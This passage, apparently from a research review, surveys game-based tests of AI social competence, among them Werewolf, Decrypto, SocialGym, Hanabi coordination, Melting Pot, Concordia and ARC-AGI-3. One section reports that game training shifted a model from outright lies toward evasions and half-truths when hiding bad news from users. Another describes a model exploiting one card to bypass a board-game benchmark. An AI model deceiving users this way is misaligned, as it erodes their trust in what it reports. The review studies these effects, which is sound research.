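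|---|---|---|
| Talk to each other | 56% | 96% |
| Reason privately in writing | 69% | 22% |
| Neither | 73% | 30% |

The middle row matters because a model that loses its turn to speak also loses a chance to think in writing. Private reasoning restored little of the villagers' advantage, so the advantage came from what other players told them. This is better evidence that conversation matters than anything from Cicero's games with people. But much of the benefit came from the Seer, a villager who can inspect one player each night and needs to tell the others the result, and passing on a fact is a modest social skill. The models' ranking also depended little on discussion. Without it, they kept nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.91), although the gap between best and worst fell from 725 Elo points to 232.

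Every player in both studies was a language model, so even if winning varied social games is social intelligence, these results show it only among language models.

### Asking players what others know

Researchers can also stop the game and ask a player what somebody else believes. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, do this in a word game. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice gets a code, such as 2-3-4, and gives a hint for each digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, each try to guess the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords but sees all the earlier hints and codes. Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns and lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, so Alice needs hints that Bob will understand but Eve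 won't.

Two programs can score well together without being able to play with people. The researchers wrote simple programs that choose and decode hints using a table of how similar words are. Pairs that shared a table never misunderstood a hint and outperformed all the language-model pairs tested. But a program with one table may use "oil" as a hint for "fire", while another table doesn't include "oil" among the thousand words closest to "fire". When the programs replaced the person decoding a human partner's hints in ten recorded games, they lost every time. The original human decoders had won four of the ten, and the best language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won about 17%.

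Two of the questions come from a classic experiment in which children see a sweets box that turns out to hold pencils. Eve first guesses the keywords. The researchers then reveal them and, in separate runs, ask what she had thought they were or what a second eavesdropper who hadn't seen them would think. Eve passes the easy version if she gives any answer other than the true keywords, and most models did well. The hard version requires her to reproduce her original guess, which no model did more than 10% of the time. The hard version is a severe test because Eve must match four words exactly without seeing her earlier answer.

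For the third question, the researchers asked Alice to predict Eve's guess after Alice had chosen her hints. All the models except Llama 3.1-70B predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would get the code right, although she did so only about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Reminding them that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference. If Alice expected Eve to break the code, she should have chosen different hints.

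Llama did better on these questions than reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, although it was older and generally weaker. All of these models are now old, so the results provide little evidence of how current ones would do. The method is still useful because it can distinguish scoring well in a game from understanding the other players in it. Lupu and colleagues warn against treating success at Decrypto as general theory of mind, because the game doesn't test whether a model understands intentions or emotions.

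They also compared a small Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained on theory-of-mind problems. If the problems and the game require the same ability, the trained version should have played better. It did slightly worse, though with so few games the difference could be chance. *EnactToM* (2026) found that several models score much higher on direct questions about beliefs than on tasks that require them to act on the answers. This weakens the case for using ToMBench, a set of direct questions, to check what game ratings mean.

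### Practising three games and playing three others

Two of SocialGym's makers, Keyu He and Maarten Sap, then worked with five colleagues to train models on some of its games. He and colleagues chose Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and had it practise Insider, Werewolf and Undercover, in which a minority has a slightly different secret word from everyone else. They kept Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon for testing. The model first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. It then learned by trial and error, with a reward based on whether its side won. The opponent in training was Gemma-3-27B, and these were its win rates against that opponent:

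| Stage of training | Three practised games | Three other games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 rounds of trial and error | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 rounds | 85.6% | 44.7% |

At 180 rounds, the model's gain in the other games was just under a third of its gain in the practised ones. Imitation alone helped greatly with the practised games but hardly at all with the others. Between 180 and 240 rounds, the model got better at the practised games and worse at the others, so anyone who watched only the practised games would have thought it was still improving socially.

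Even a third is probably an overestimate. The researchers chose the 180-round version because it did best in the other games. When they repeated the training from the start, the model again reached about 81% in the practised games, but after 180 rounds it won 38.1% of the others, no more than the untrained model. Ten runs with a lighter version of the training, which they didn't select this way, averaged 75.0% in the practised games and 45.8% in the others. In those runs, about a sixth of the gain carried over. All ten still beat the imitation stage, so some transfer is real.

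The gain against a new opponent also depended on the role. On the majority side, which has to find the hidden players, the model improved by about 16 points against both Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played. On the hidden side, which has to deceive the majority, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B. In a wider test of 17 games, the trained models of all three sizes improved at hidden-role games, and two of them improved at bargaining. None improved significantly at bluffing games or games of open alliances.

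Some of what the model learned looks like ordinary good play. As a villager, it more often called for a vote against a named player, and villagers' votes became more united. But 43% of its speeches were near-copies of something another player had said, up from 19%. Villagers echoed their teammates to line up votes, sometimes repeating their own names, and hidden players echoed the majority to blend in. People would probably notice the copying quickly. No people played in these games, so the study can't show whether any of the gain would carry over to games with people.

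The researchers also looked for effects outside games, using conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Outright lies fell from 47% of conversations after imitation to 31% after 240 rounds, while evasions and half-truths rose from 27% to 45%. Honest answers were about as common as before. In the games, the model had also moved from false statements that others could check towards accusing players it knew to be innocent. A style of deception therefore carried over from the games to conversation, and it cannot be detected from a higher win rate.

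Written advice carried over to new games even less than training did. He, Zhou and Sap had GPT-5-mini study ten of its own games and write itself a strategy guide. With a guide to Werewolf, it won 67% of its games as the werewolves, up from 37%. Guides written from other games brought no clear improvement on average, and neither did a single guide based on all of them.

A different reward may teach skills that carry over better to new games. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), the reward depends on how well the model identifies hidden roles and how often other players vote in ways that help it. The trained model improved across games with different structures and numbers of players, and kept its advantage against other language models it hadn't faced in training.

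He and colleagues' results are mainly a warning about models that have practised the test, like Messick's musicians who already knew the sight-reading piece. Poor transfer doesn't prove that the score of a model that hasn't practised is meaningless. It is often hard to tell which general models have practised, because developers don't usually publish all their training data.

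## Testing with unfamiliar partners

A test designer can keep the game but pair the system with partners it didn't train with. The system then can't rely on a private code, or on habits that only its training partners shared. How strongly a good score indicates that the system can play well with people depends on where the new partners come from.

In zero-shot coordination, the partners are agents that the same method produced in separate training runs. In ad hoc teamwork, the partners can be any agents, including humans, programs that follow hand-written rules and agents trained by other methods. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, draw this distinction because a method can succeed at zero-shot coordination simply by making all its training runs arrive at the same way of playing, which other partners may not share.

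### Other-play and off-belief learning

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced with the lever game, stops agents from settling on one of several equivalent options by accident. During training, it randomly relabels the partner's equivalent options, so that the partner's "lever 3" may turn out to be lever 7. The agent maximises

average over φ of J(π, φ(π)),

where φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. Let *p* be the probability that the agent chooses one of the nine levers that pay 1. After relabelling, its partner is equally likely to end up at any of the nine, so the expected score is

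*p*²/9 + 0.9(1 − *p*)².

This is 0.11 when *p* is 1 and 0.9 when *p* is 0. The agent therefore learns to choose the tenth lever, and so does every other agent trained this way.

In Hanabi, other-play swaps the colours during training, so an agent can't use "red" to mean "play your newest card" when its partner may hear "blue" instead. But a code that treats all colours alike still works after the swap. In 2021 Siu, Peña and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* that some other-play agents use colour hints to tell a partner to discard the fifth card, a convention that a human partner would need many games to notice.

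Off-belief learning restricts what an agent may infer from its partner's past moves. At level 1, the agent interprets them as if the partner had moved at random, so from the hint "red" it learns only which cards are red, not why the partner mentioned them. At level 2, it assumes that the partner plays at level 1, so it can infer that a card the partner points out as red is probably playable. Each further level builds on the one below. Because every training run starts from the same literal reading and goes through the same levels, separate runs end up with almost the same conventions.

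Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, measured how such agents score in two-player Hanabi with different kinds of partner:

| Agent | With a copy | With agents from the same method | With other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
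| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| SmartBot (hand-written rules) | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |

Both methods do almost perfectly on the zero-shot test. But the level-4 agent, which scored 24.2 with copies, averaged only 13.5 with programs of other origins. That average depends on which programs were in the pool. They included one that moves at random and several closely related to the other-play agent. A different pool might well reverse the ranking in the last column.

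Other-play assumes that the partner has prepared for strangers in the same way. Human Hanabi players instead commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterwards what went wrong.

### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, applies the idea of unfamiliar partners to many games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates the environment, called the substrate, from the other players in it, called the background population. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like. Testers then put the agents into the same substrate with an unfamiliar background population.

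One of the 21 substrates is Clean Up, where players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody leaves the picking to clean the river. Leibo and colleagues trained one type of background player that cleans only when others are cleaning. A newcomer has to find this out by playing. The suite has more than 80 such combinations, which come in several forms:

- **Resident:** the tested agents are in the majority and have to cope with a few strangers.
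- **Visitor:** the tested agents are in the minority and have to fit in with the local habits.
- **Universalization:** copies of one tested agent fill every seat, to show what would happen if everybody behaved like that.

The score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding their partners, and is usually scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 0 and an agent trained on the same test scores 1.

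The tests revealed weaknesses that didn't show in training scores. In a version of the stag hunt, where cooperation pays only if the other player cooperates too, some agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did about as well with their training partners as selfish agents did with theirs. With strangers, they did little better than random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so anyone who didn't cooperate could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained on the group's reward learned to do significantly better than chance.

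Leibo and colleagues also found that background players earned more, on average, alongside agents trained on the group's reward, although those agents mostly scored lower themselves. An agent can therefore benefit unfamiliar partners and still rank low, because the main score doesn't include what those partners earn.

A later contest showed that new partners are not enough to test social competence if the environment is familiar. Twenty-three teams entered agents, which the organisers tested in 51 unseen combinations. According to *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the winner reportedly used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular environments. Tešić and colleagues estimated each entry's abilities from how its scores varied with the social demands of the tests. The top entries were more likely to score well on tests that demanded no cooperative ability, and some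 lower-scoring entries seemed to be better at cooperating. These estimates depend on the organisers' labels for each test's demands, which Tešić and colleagues think need refining. Still, the contest evidently allowed entrants to win partly by doing well where cooperation didn't matter.

### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference used a similar protocol for language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes five settings written in ordinary language. Merchants haggle over fruit, friends choose a pub, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players can attempt any action they can describe, and a language model acting as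 Game Master decides what happens.

The organisers chose situations in which a player generally does well only by finding gains for both sides. They tested the agents in 14 unseen scenarios with unfamiliar partners, who might be stubborn, naively generous or willing to cooperate only if others did. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, and the 25 teams supplied only the scaffolding around it.

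On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), the agents averaged 0.43. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower on scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues expected this pattern if the contest really tested cooperation. The pattern is only mild support for that conclusion, because a scenario that calls for persuasion may be harder for other reasons too.

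The agents' ranking changed with their partners. After the first phase, the five leading agents and the baseline played one another in a final. The agent that had been first came last, below the baseline, and the agent that had been fourth came first. Only 24 Elo points had separated these two in the first phase, which predicts a win rate of 53% for the higher-rated agent, so their original order may have been luck. In the final, the agent that had been fourth finished 128 points ahead of the other.

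Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the unseen ones. Smith and colleagues therefore warn that the low scores may partly reflect overfitting rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate. Gemma 2 also sometimes failed to produce relevant answers, and it is far weaker than the general models of late 2026.

### Human proxies for Hanabi

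The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge uses human proxies as the unfamiliar partners. Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi from the website hanab.live. They cloned the site's players by training a network to predict each player's next move. The clones were fragile. In one test, three copies playing together scored zero in 71% of games, because a single odd move could lead to positions that the recorded games didn't cover.

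The researchers therefore trained the clones further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human habits. The training minimises

(1 − λ) × (self-play loss) + λ × D,

where D measures how far the proxy's move probabilities differ from the clone's. With λ at 0, this would be ordinary self-play, which produced agents that were weak or played unlike people. With λ at 1, the proxy would simply stay a clone. The penalty let the proxies become sturdier without inventing a language of their own, and the three-player proxies scored zero in only about 0.3% of games.

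The two-player proxies' most likely move matched the human player's move 63% of the time, and the human move was among their four most likely moves 95% of the time. With three players, exact matches dropped to about 43%. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information as people did about the cards they played.

Developers who want to test an agent can't download the proxies. They register the experiment in advance and receive a key to an online interface, which allows one run of 1,000 games. They also get 3,079 human games to train on. The leaderboard gives the mean and median scores, and an optional second part tests how well the agent predicts human moves. These are the initial results:

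| Method | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 | 22 | – | – |
| Training with a clone as partner | 19.4 | 20 | 11.9 | 12 |
| Training with a varied population of agents | 14.0 | 16 | 11.6 | 6 |
| Other-play | 13.9 | 19 | 12.9 | 18 |
| Clone improved by penalised self-play | 12.8 | 15 | 14.0 | 16 |
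| Self-play | 10.2 | 14 | 6.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the site's conventions | 9.9 | 0 | 14.6 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 0 | 14.4 | 18 |
| Clone alone | 2.1 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Proxies with each other | 22.8 | 23 | 20.9 | 21 |

The best two-player agent was trained with off-belief learning, without any human games. Off-belief learning starts from the literal meaning of hints, and human conventions apparently stay close enough to those meanings for the agent to play well with human-like partners. Other-play, which also does very well at zero-shot coordination, scored seven points lower. This is good evidence that success with separately trained partners doesn't guarantee success with human-like ones.

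The language model DeepSeek-R1 had no training for Hanabi. With two players and a description of the conventions, it scored zero in at least half its games. Given its overall mean, the remaining games must have averaged at least nearly 20, so it seems to have either played well or lost all its lives. With three players, it had the highest mean of any tested agent. But it played only 100 games in each condition, so its lead of 0.6 could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so its scores are poor evidence about current models.

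### Whom the proxies represent

All the games used to build the proxies follow the H-group conventions, a set of strategies that players on hanab.live developed together. Dizdarević and colleagues say the conventions include many techniques that players learn gradually and combine in different ways, so the records still contain a variety of styles. The proxies are therefore more varied than a single fixed strategy would be, but that doesn't make them typical of people who have never heard of the conventions.

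The records also seem to come from unusually good games. The released two-player games average 23.4 points, with none below 13, while Kantack reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on the same site. Part of the difference may come from players who quit. Bard and colleagues looked informally at online games and found that people often gave up once a perfect score was out of reach, which they warned biases the data.

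DeepSeek-R1's two-player score nearly doubled when the researchers told it the conventions. A clever person new to the site would presumably also score poorly without them, and we wouldn't conclude that this person lacked social competence. To interpret a low score, we would need to know how well people who don't know the conventions score with the proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between people and proxies to future work. For now, a high score shows that an agent plays well with experienced players from one community.

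### What people say about their partners

Researchers can also ask people what an agent was like to play with. In their 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, without telling them which was which. The scores with the two partners did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, felt they understood it better and thought it was the better player.

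Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with it, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the rating scale allowed. Dislike of the other-play agent came mainly from experienced players, while novices rated the two agents about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts play by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. One participant complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

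With only 29 people, a moderate difference in scores could have gone unnoticed. The 2025 experiment was much larger. Siu and colleagues had 241 people each play four games with one of eight programs and four with another, and left out the first game with each. Participants earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to want a partner who helped them win. They rated each partner's teamwork on a scale from 0 to 35. These are the correlations between that rating and various measures, with and without the program that moved at random:

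| Measure | All eight programs | Without the random program |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with copies | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with agents from the same method | – | 0.23 |
| Score with other programs | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Discarding a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The joint score was a weak predictor of how people rated a partner. With the random program excluded, the correlation was 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and a game score ten points higher went with a rating only two points higher. Siu and colleagues also conclude that an agent's scores with other AI predict people's ratings better than its scores with people do. The evidence for that is thin because the measures taken without people have just one value per program. The comparison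 therefore rests on at most eight programs, and only five of them have a score with agents from the same method.

People reacted strongly to moves that looked foolish. They could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the partner played a card, the partner had known the card was unplayable.

People gave the off-belief agents some of the highest ratings, even though the level-4 agent did badly with other programs. They gave the other-play agent low ratings, although it had the best average with other programs. Off-belief learning also did better than other-play with the human proxies, so for these two methods, results with the proxies matched people's opinions better than results with the pool of programs did.

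Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, have since developed two questionnaires for such studies. One covers how cooperative a partner seems during a task, for example whether it makes its intentions clear, behaves predictably and responds to guidance. The other covers the sense of being a team, including whether people feel they contributed. Both have versions for human partners, so researchers can compare people and programs on the same scale. Attig and colleagues tested the questionnaires in three studies with a total of 409 people, using a cooperative card game, a language model and a decision-support system. Both questionnaires distinguished between partners that differed in how well they cooperated. Attig and colleagues state that the questionnaires measure the experience of cooperating, not its results.

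### Overcooked in November 2026

Scores and opinions agreed in a recent experiment with the cooking game Overcooked. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* presents an agent that trained in thousands of computer-generated kitchens with partners of varying skill. The agent also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which depends partly on what its partner does.

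The researchers recruited 73 people and assigned each to one of two kitchens. Everyone played one short game with each of six types of agent, in random order. The new agent, which had never seen either kitchen, scored significantly higher with people than the other five, four of which had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

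The agent does seem to respond to its partner. The researchers could estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and the estimates loosely matched people's own accounts of their experience with the game. In one situation with AI partners, the agent put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, relying on the partner to add the next one. With a weak partner, it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would be cooked.

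This is closer to social competence than repeating a fixed routine, although the agent can only cook. But its advantage with people may come partly from knowing how to handle unusual kitchens. Gessler and colleagues had found that self-play agents often fail in Overcooked because they lack varied experience, and this agent had much more of it than most of its rivals.

### When the partners become the syllabus

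Test partners are no longer unfamiliar once developers train agents to play with them. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, trained Hanabi agents with a range of hand-written partners. Most agents learned to play well only with the partners they had trained with, but training with one particular partner led to a much more general way of playing. If developers can train with a leaderboard's fixed pool of partners, the leaderboard rewards narrow and general skill equally.

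Hiding the partners, as the Hanabi challenge does, protects a test better than using frozen opponents, as MindGames does, because developers can't play against the hidden proxies repeatedly. But developers can still train agents for the same community of players. Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent with a clone built from their full collection of two-player games, and it scored 22.6 with the proxies, almost as much as the proxies score with each other. Anyone who gathered enough games from the site could try the same. The resulting agent would be a good partner for the site's players, but its score would be little evidence of how well it would play with anyone else.

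New human partners avoid this problem but take time. Each session in the 2021 Hanabi experiment lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours and produced six games, for a total of about 174. A developer gets 1,000 games from the proxies in a single run. Even with 241 participants, Siu and colleagues could test only eight of the programs they had collected. A sensible compromise is to use proxies to discard bad agents and people to judge the few that remain.

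### Being liked and being helpful

An agent that people like may not be the one that helps them most. Siu and colleagues suggest training future agents to avoid moves that people perceive as irrational. But some excellent moves look irrational at first. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which commentators initially took for a mistake. An agent trained to please its partner might give up such moves and lower the team's score. As an alternative, Siu and colleagues mention explaining the agent's reasoning to people beforehand.

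The joint score is also an imperfect measure of how much an agent helps, because people adapt. In the 2021 experiment, scores rose from the first set of games to the second, probably because the participants were learning. To account for this, a designer should have the same people play with the agent and with other partners, including humans, and balance the order.

People's opinions still matter because social competence includes getting others to keep cooperating. Some participants in 2021 found that playing with the other-play agent took little effort because they had stopped trying to work with it. Three games with each partner are probably too few to show how much that would harm a team in the long run.

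## Testing with unfamiliar games

A developer who knows which game a test will use can prepare a system for it, however well the organisers hide the other players. The winner of the Melting Pot contest reportedly did this. Organisers can make such preparation much harder by keeping the game secret too.

### Rules revealed when play begins

In general game playing, a program has to play games that its developers may never have heard of. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* describes the contests in this field, which Stanford professor Michael Genesereth largely shaped. Programs running on ordinary laptops compete at games such as Connect Four and Hex, and receive the rules, written in a formal mathematical language, only at the start. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, could not play competently in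 such a contest, because it needs the rules in advance so that it can train.

A program can use formal rules to simulate the game. From any position, it can work out the legal moves, the position that follows each one, and who has won at the end. Monte Carlo tree search needs nothing else, and CadiaPlayer, a program from Reykjavik University, won the main contest with it in 2007, 2008 and 2012. The program plays thousands of quick games from the current position, at first with random moves, and records how often each move leads to a win. To choose which move to explore next, it takes the one with the highest value of

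*w*/*n* + *C* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of simulated games that began with that move, *w* is how many of them it won, *N* is the total number of simulated games, and *C* sets how much the program explores. Suppose that one move has won 60 of 100 simulated games and another has won 5 of 10. With *C* at 1, the first move gets 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and the second gets 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19. The program therefore explores the second move, because it knows less about it. When time runs out, it plays the move that has done best.

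Hiding the game from developers stops them from building in a strategy for it, but they can still build in a general method for finding one. With such a method, a program can win unfamiliar games without representing what a particular opponent believes or wants. The early contests made this easier because their rule language could describe only games without chance or hidden information, and the players couldn't talk. A good record in unfamiliar games therefore shows that a program isn't narrow, but it doesn't show that the program is socially competent.

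Scientific American proposes a successor, the "Gardner test", which gives the rules in plain English so that language models can play. It is named after Martin Gardner, who wrote about variants of tic-tac-toe, including one where the first player to make three in a row loses. This reversal exposes a player who only repeats the usual strategy. A player who breaks any rule fails the test, however well it plays otherwise. This suits a test of rule-following, but in a social game it would confuse avoiding errors with social skill, as happened in the MindGames rankings. A designer would do better to report rule-breaking separately.

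### A hundred popular games

In 2026 Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues proposed a much broader test. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, one model would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store without having trained on any of them. It would get about as much playing time as a person needs, perhaps tens of hours for each game.

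NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises the argument by Togelius and colleagues that the famous victories came from systems tuned to one game. Programs that learn by trial and error master the exact situations they practised, and can fail when the colours or positions on the screen shift. Search methods are more general, but they need fast and accurate simulations, which most modern video games can't supply. Language models can succeed at well-known games, but often with software that developers wrote for that game to interpret the screen, manage memory and carry out moves. Without it, their performance drops sharply. Togelius and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contain a lot of text but few records of game positions and actions.

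The time limit matters as much as the number of games. 8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes a program of the same name that plays Slay the Spire, a single-player game about fighting up a tower with a deck of cards that the player improves along the way. The program learned from scratch by playing about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer, and then won 90 of 100 games at a high difficulty. At an hour a game, the same practice would take a person more than 1,500 years. A developer with enough computers could train a separate specialist this way for each of 100 games. A limit of tens of hours rules that out and tests how efficiently a system acquires a skill, which Chollet distinguishes from having the skill.

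Popular games are an awkward choice for testing language models because players have published guides to them. A developer can truthfully say that a model never played a game, even if its training data included thousands of pages of advice about it. An average score over 100 games could also hide failure at the few that depend on other people. Togelius and colleagues themselves write that well-designed games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense", so people start with an advantage.

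### How quickly the results changed

Togelius and colleagues wrote that a language model facing a game it had not seen before would meet "almost certain failure". This claim was out of date by autumn 2026, at least for small turn-based games, but there was evidence for it at the time. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, failed most levels across 118 simple video games. *AI GameStore* (February 2026) tested models on 100 newly generated games, and the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of them.

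The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the games work. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs on each level with the number people needed when they first saw it. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

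These scores are for games that the organisers keep off the public site. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
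| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

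According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, far more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard set-up. The standard column is better for comparing companies' models with one another. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a puzzle remembers why they tried the last move. Unlike the scaffolding that Togelius and colleagues criticise, the adapter gives no advice about any particular game.

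Models succeed at ARC-AGI-3 in a way that resembles general game playing. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar environments into compact sets of logical rules and used its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan. Zeng and colleagues had already built software that similarly made other models write each game's mechanism as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this software, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games in July. These models have to discover the rules that earlier general game-playing programs were given, but they can then plan without considering anyone else's mind.

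Results on longer games have improved too. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best general models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, they had struggled to win at all, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The purpose-built Amber Eye is probably still well ahead at high difficulty, although it may have been tested at different settings. Slay the Spire is also popular, so models may already know a lot about it.

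### Learning an obscure board game

Epoch AI, a research group, chose Earthborne Rangers for another test because models were unlikely to have memorised it. In this card-based board game, a lone player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives (21 by Epoch's count). A model plays the opening segment ten times and can take notes. Only the better of its last two attempts counts.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that AI models' scores stayed flat however often they played. Their main weakness was handling fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5. The models also kept using the same few decks instead of exploring others, and a page of expert advice gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

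Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since GPT-6 Astra's release in September, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 was by October gaining five more objectives from ten attempts than from two. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou then identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts.

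The comparison with human learning is less exact than that title suggests. For people, Epoch subtracts the best of the first two scores from the best of the last two. For models, it compares a run of ten attempts with a separate run of two in which the model has to score right away. People knew that their early attempts wouldn't count, which may have made their improvement look bigger, although Epoch found no sign that anyone had wasted those attempts.

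GPT-6 Astra also exposed a flaw in the test. Its scores jumped because it had learned to exploit one card that let it bypass much of the game, including fatigue and the need to travel efficiently. Epoch banned the card in September, saying it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find "one weird trick". The best human player had used the same card. Finding it was clever play, so Epoch could justify the ban only by saying what the game was supposed to measure. The designer of a new social game would face the same decision if players found, for example, that they could win by voting against whoever spoke first.

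None of these results is direct evidence about social competence, because the player in Slay the Spire, Earthborne Rangers and ARC-AGI-3 has no partner to understand and nobody to deceive. But they do show that general models can play games they don't already know. A current model that does well at Werewolf could therefore be working out the game as it plays, though it may equally be using tactics it has read about.

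### New rules and new people together

A designer has to change both the game and the players to test whether a model can deal with strangers when nobody has an established way to play. The model can rely on what it knows about a familiar game even if the players are new, and copies of the model may still coordinate through shared habits in an unfamiliar game, as in Patel's Blood on the Clocktower games.

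Testing each change separately would also help. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model playing a familiar game with copies of itself scores 80% of what people score under the same conditions. It scores 70% in the familiar game with strangers and 65% in a new game with copies. If the two difficulties added up, it would score 55% in a new game with strangers. A score of 40% would suggest that the model has particular trouble reaching an understanding with strangers when there is no custom to rely on. A single low score would be much less informative, because it might only mean that the model misunderstood the rules.

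The human baseline matters here because people also do worse in new games and with new partners. Epoch's study of Earthborne Rangers is a good example of how to measure it. Between mid-July and mid-August 2026, 15 people with varied experience of games played through a text interface built on the same software that the models used, though two dropped out. They got nearly the same information as the models and up to ten attempts, and their pay included bonuses for high scores. A social version would also need all-human groups to show how well strangers normally manage the game together.

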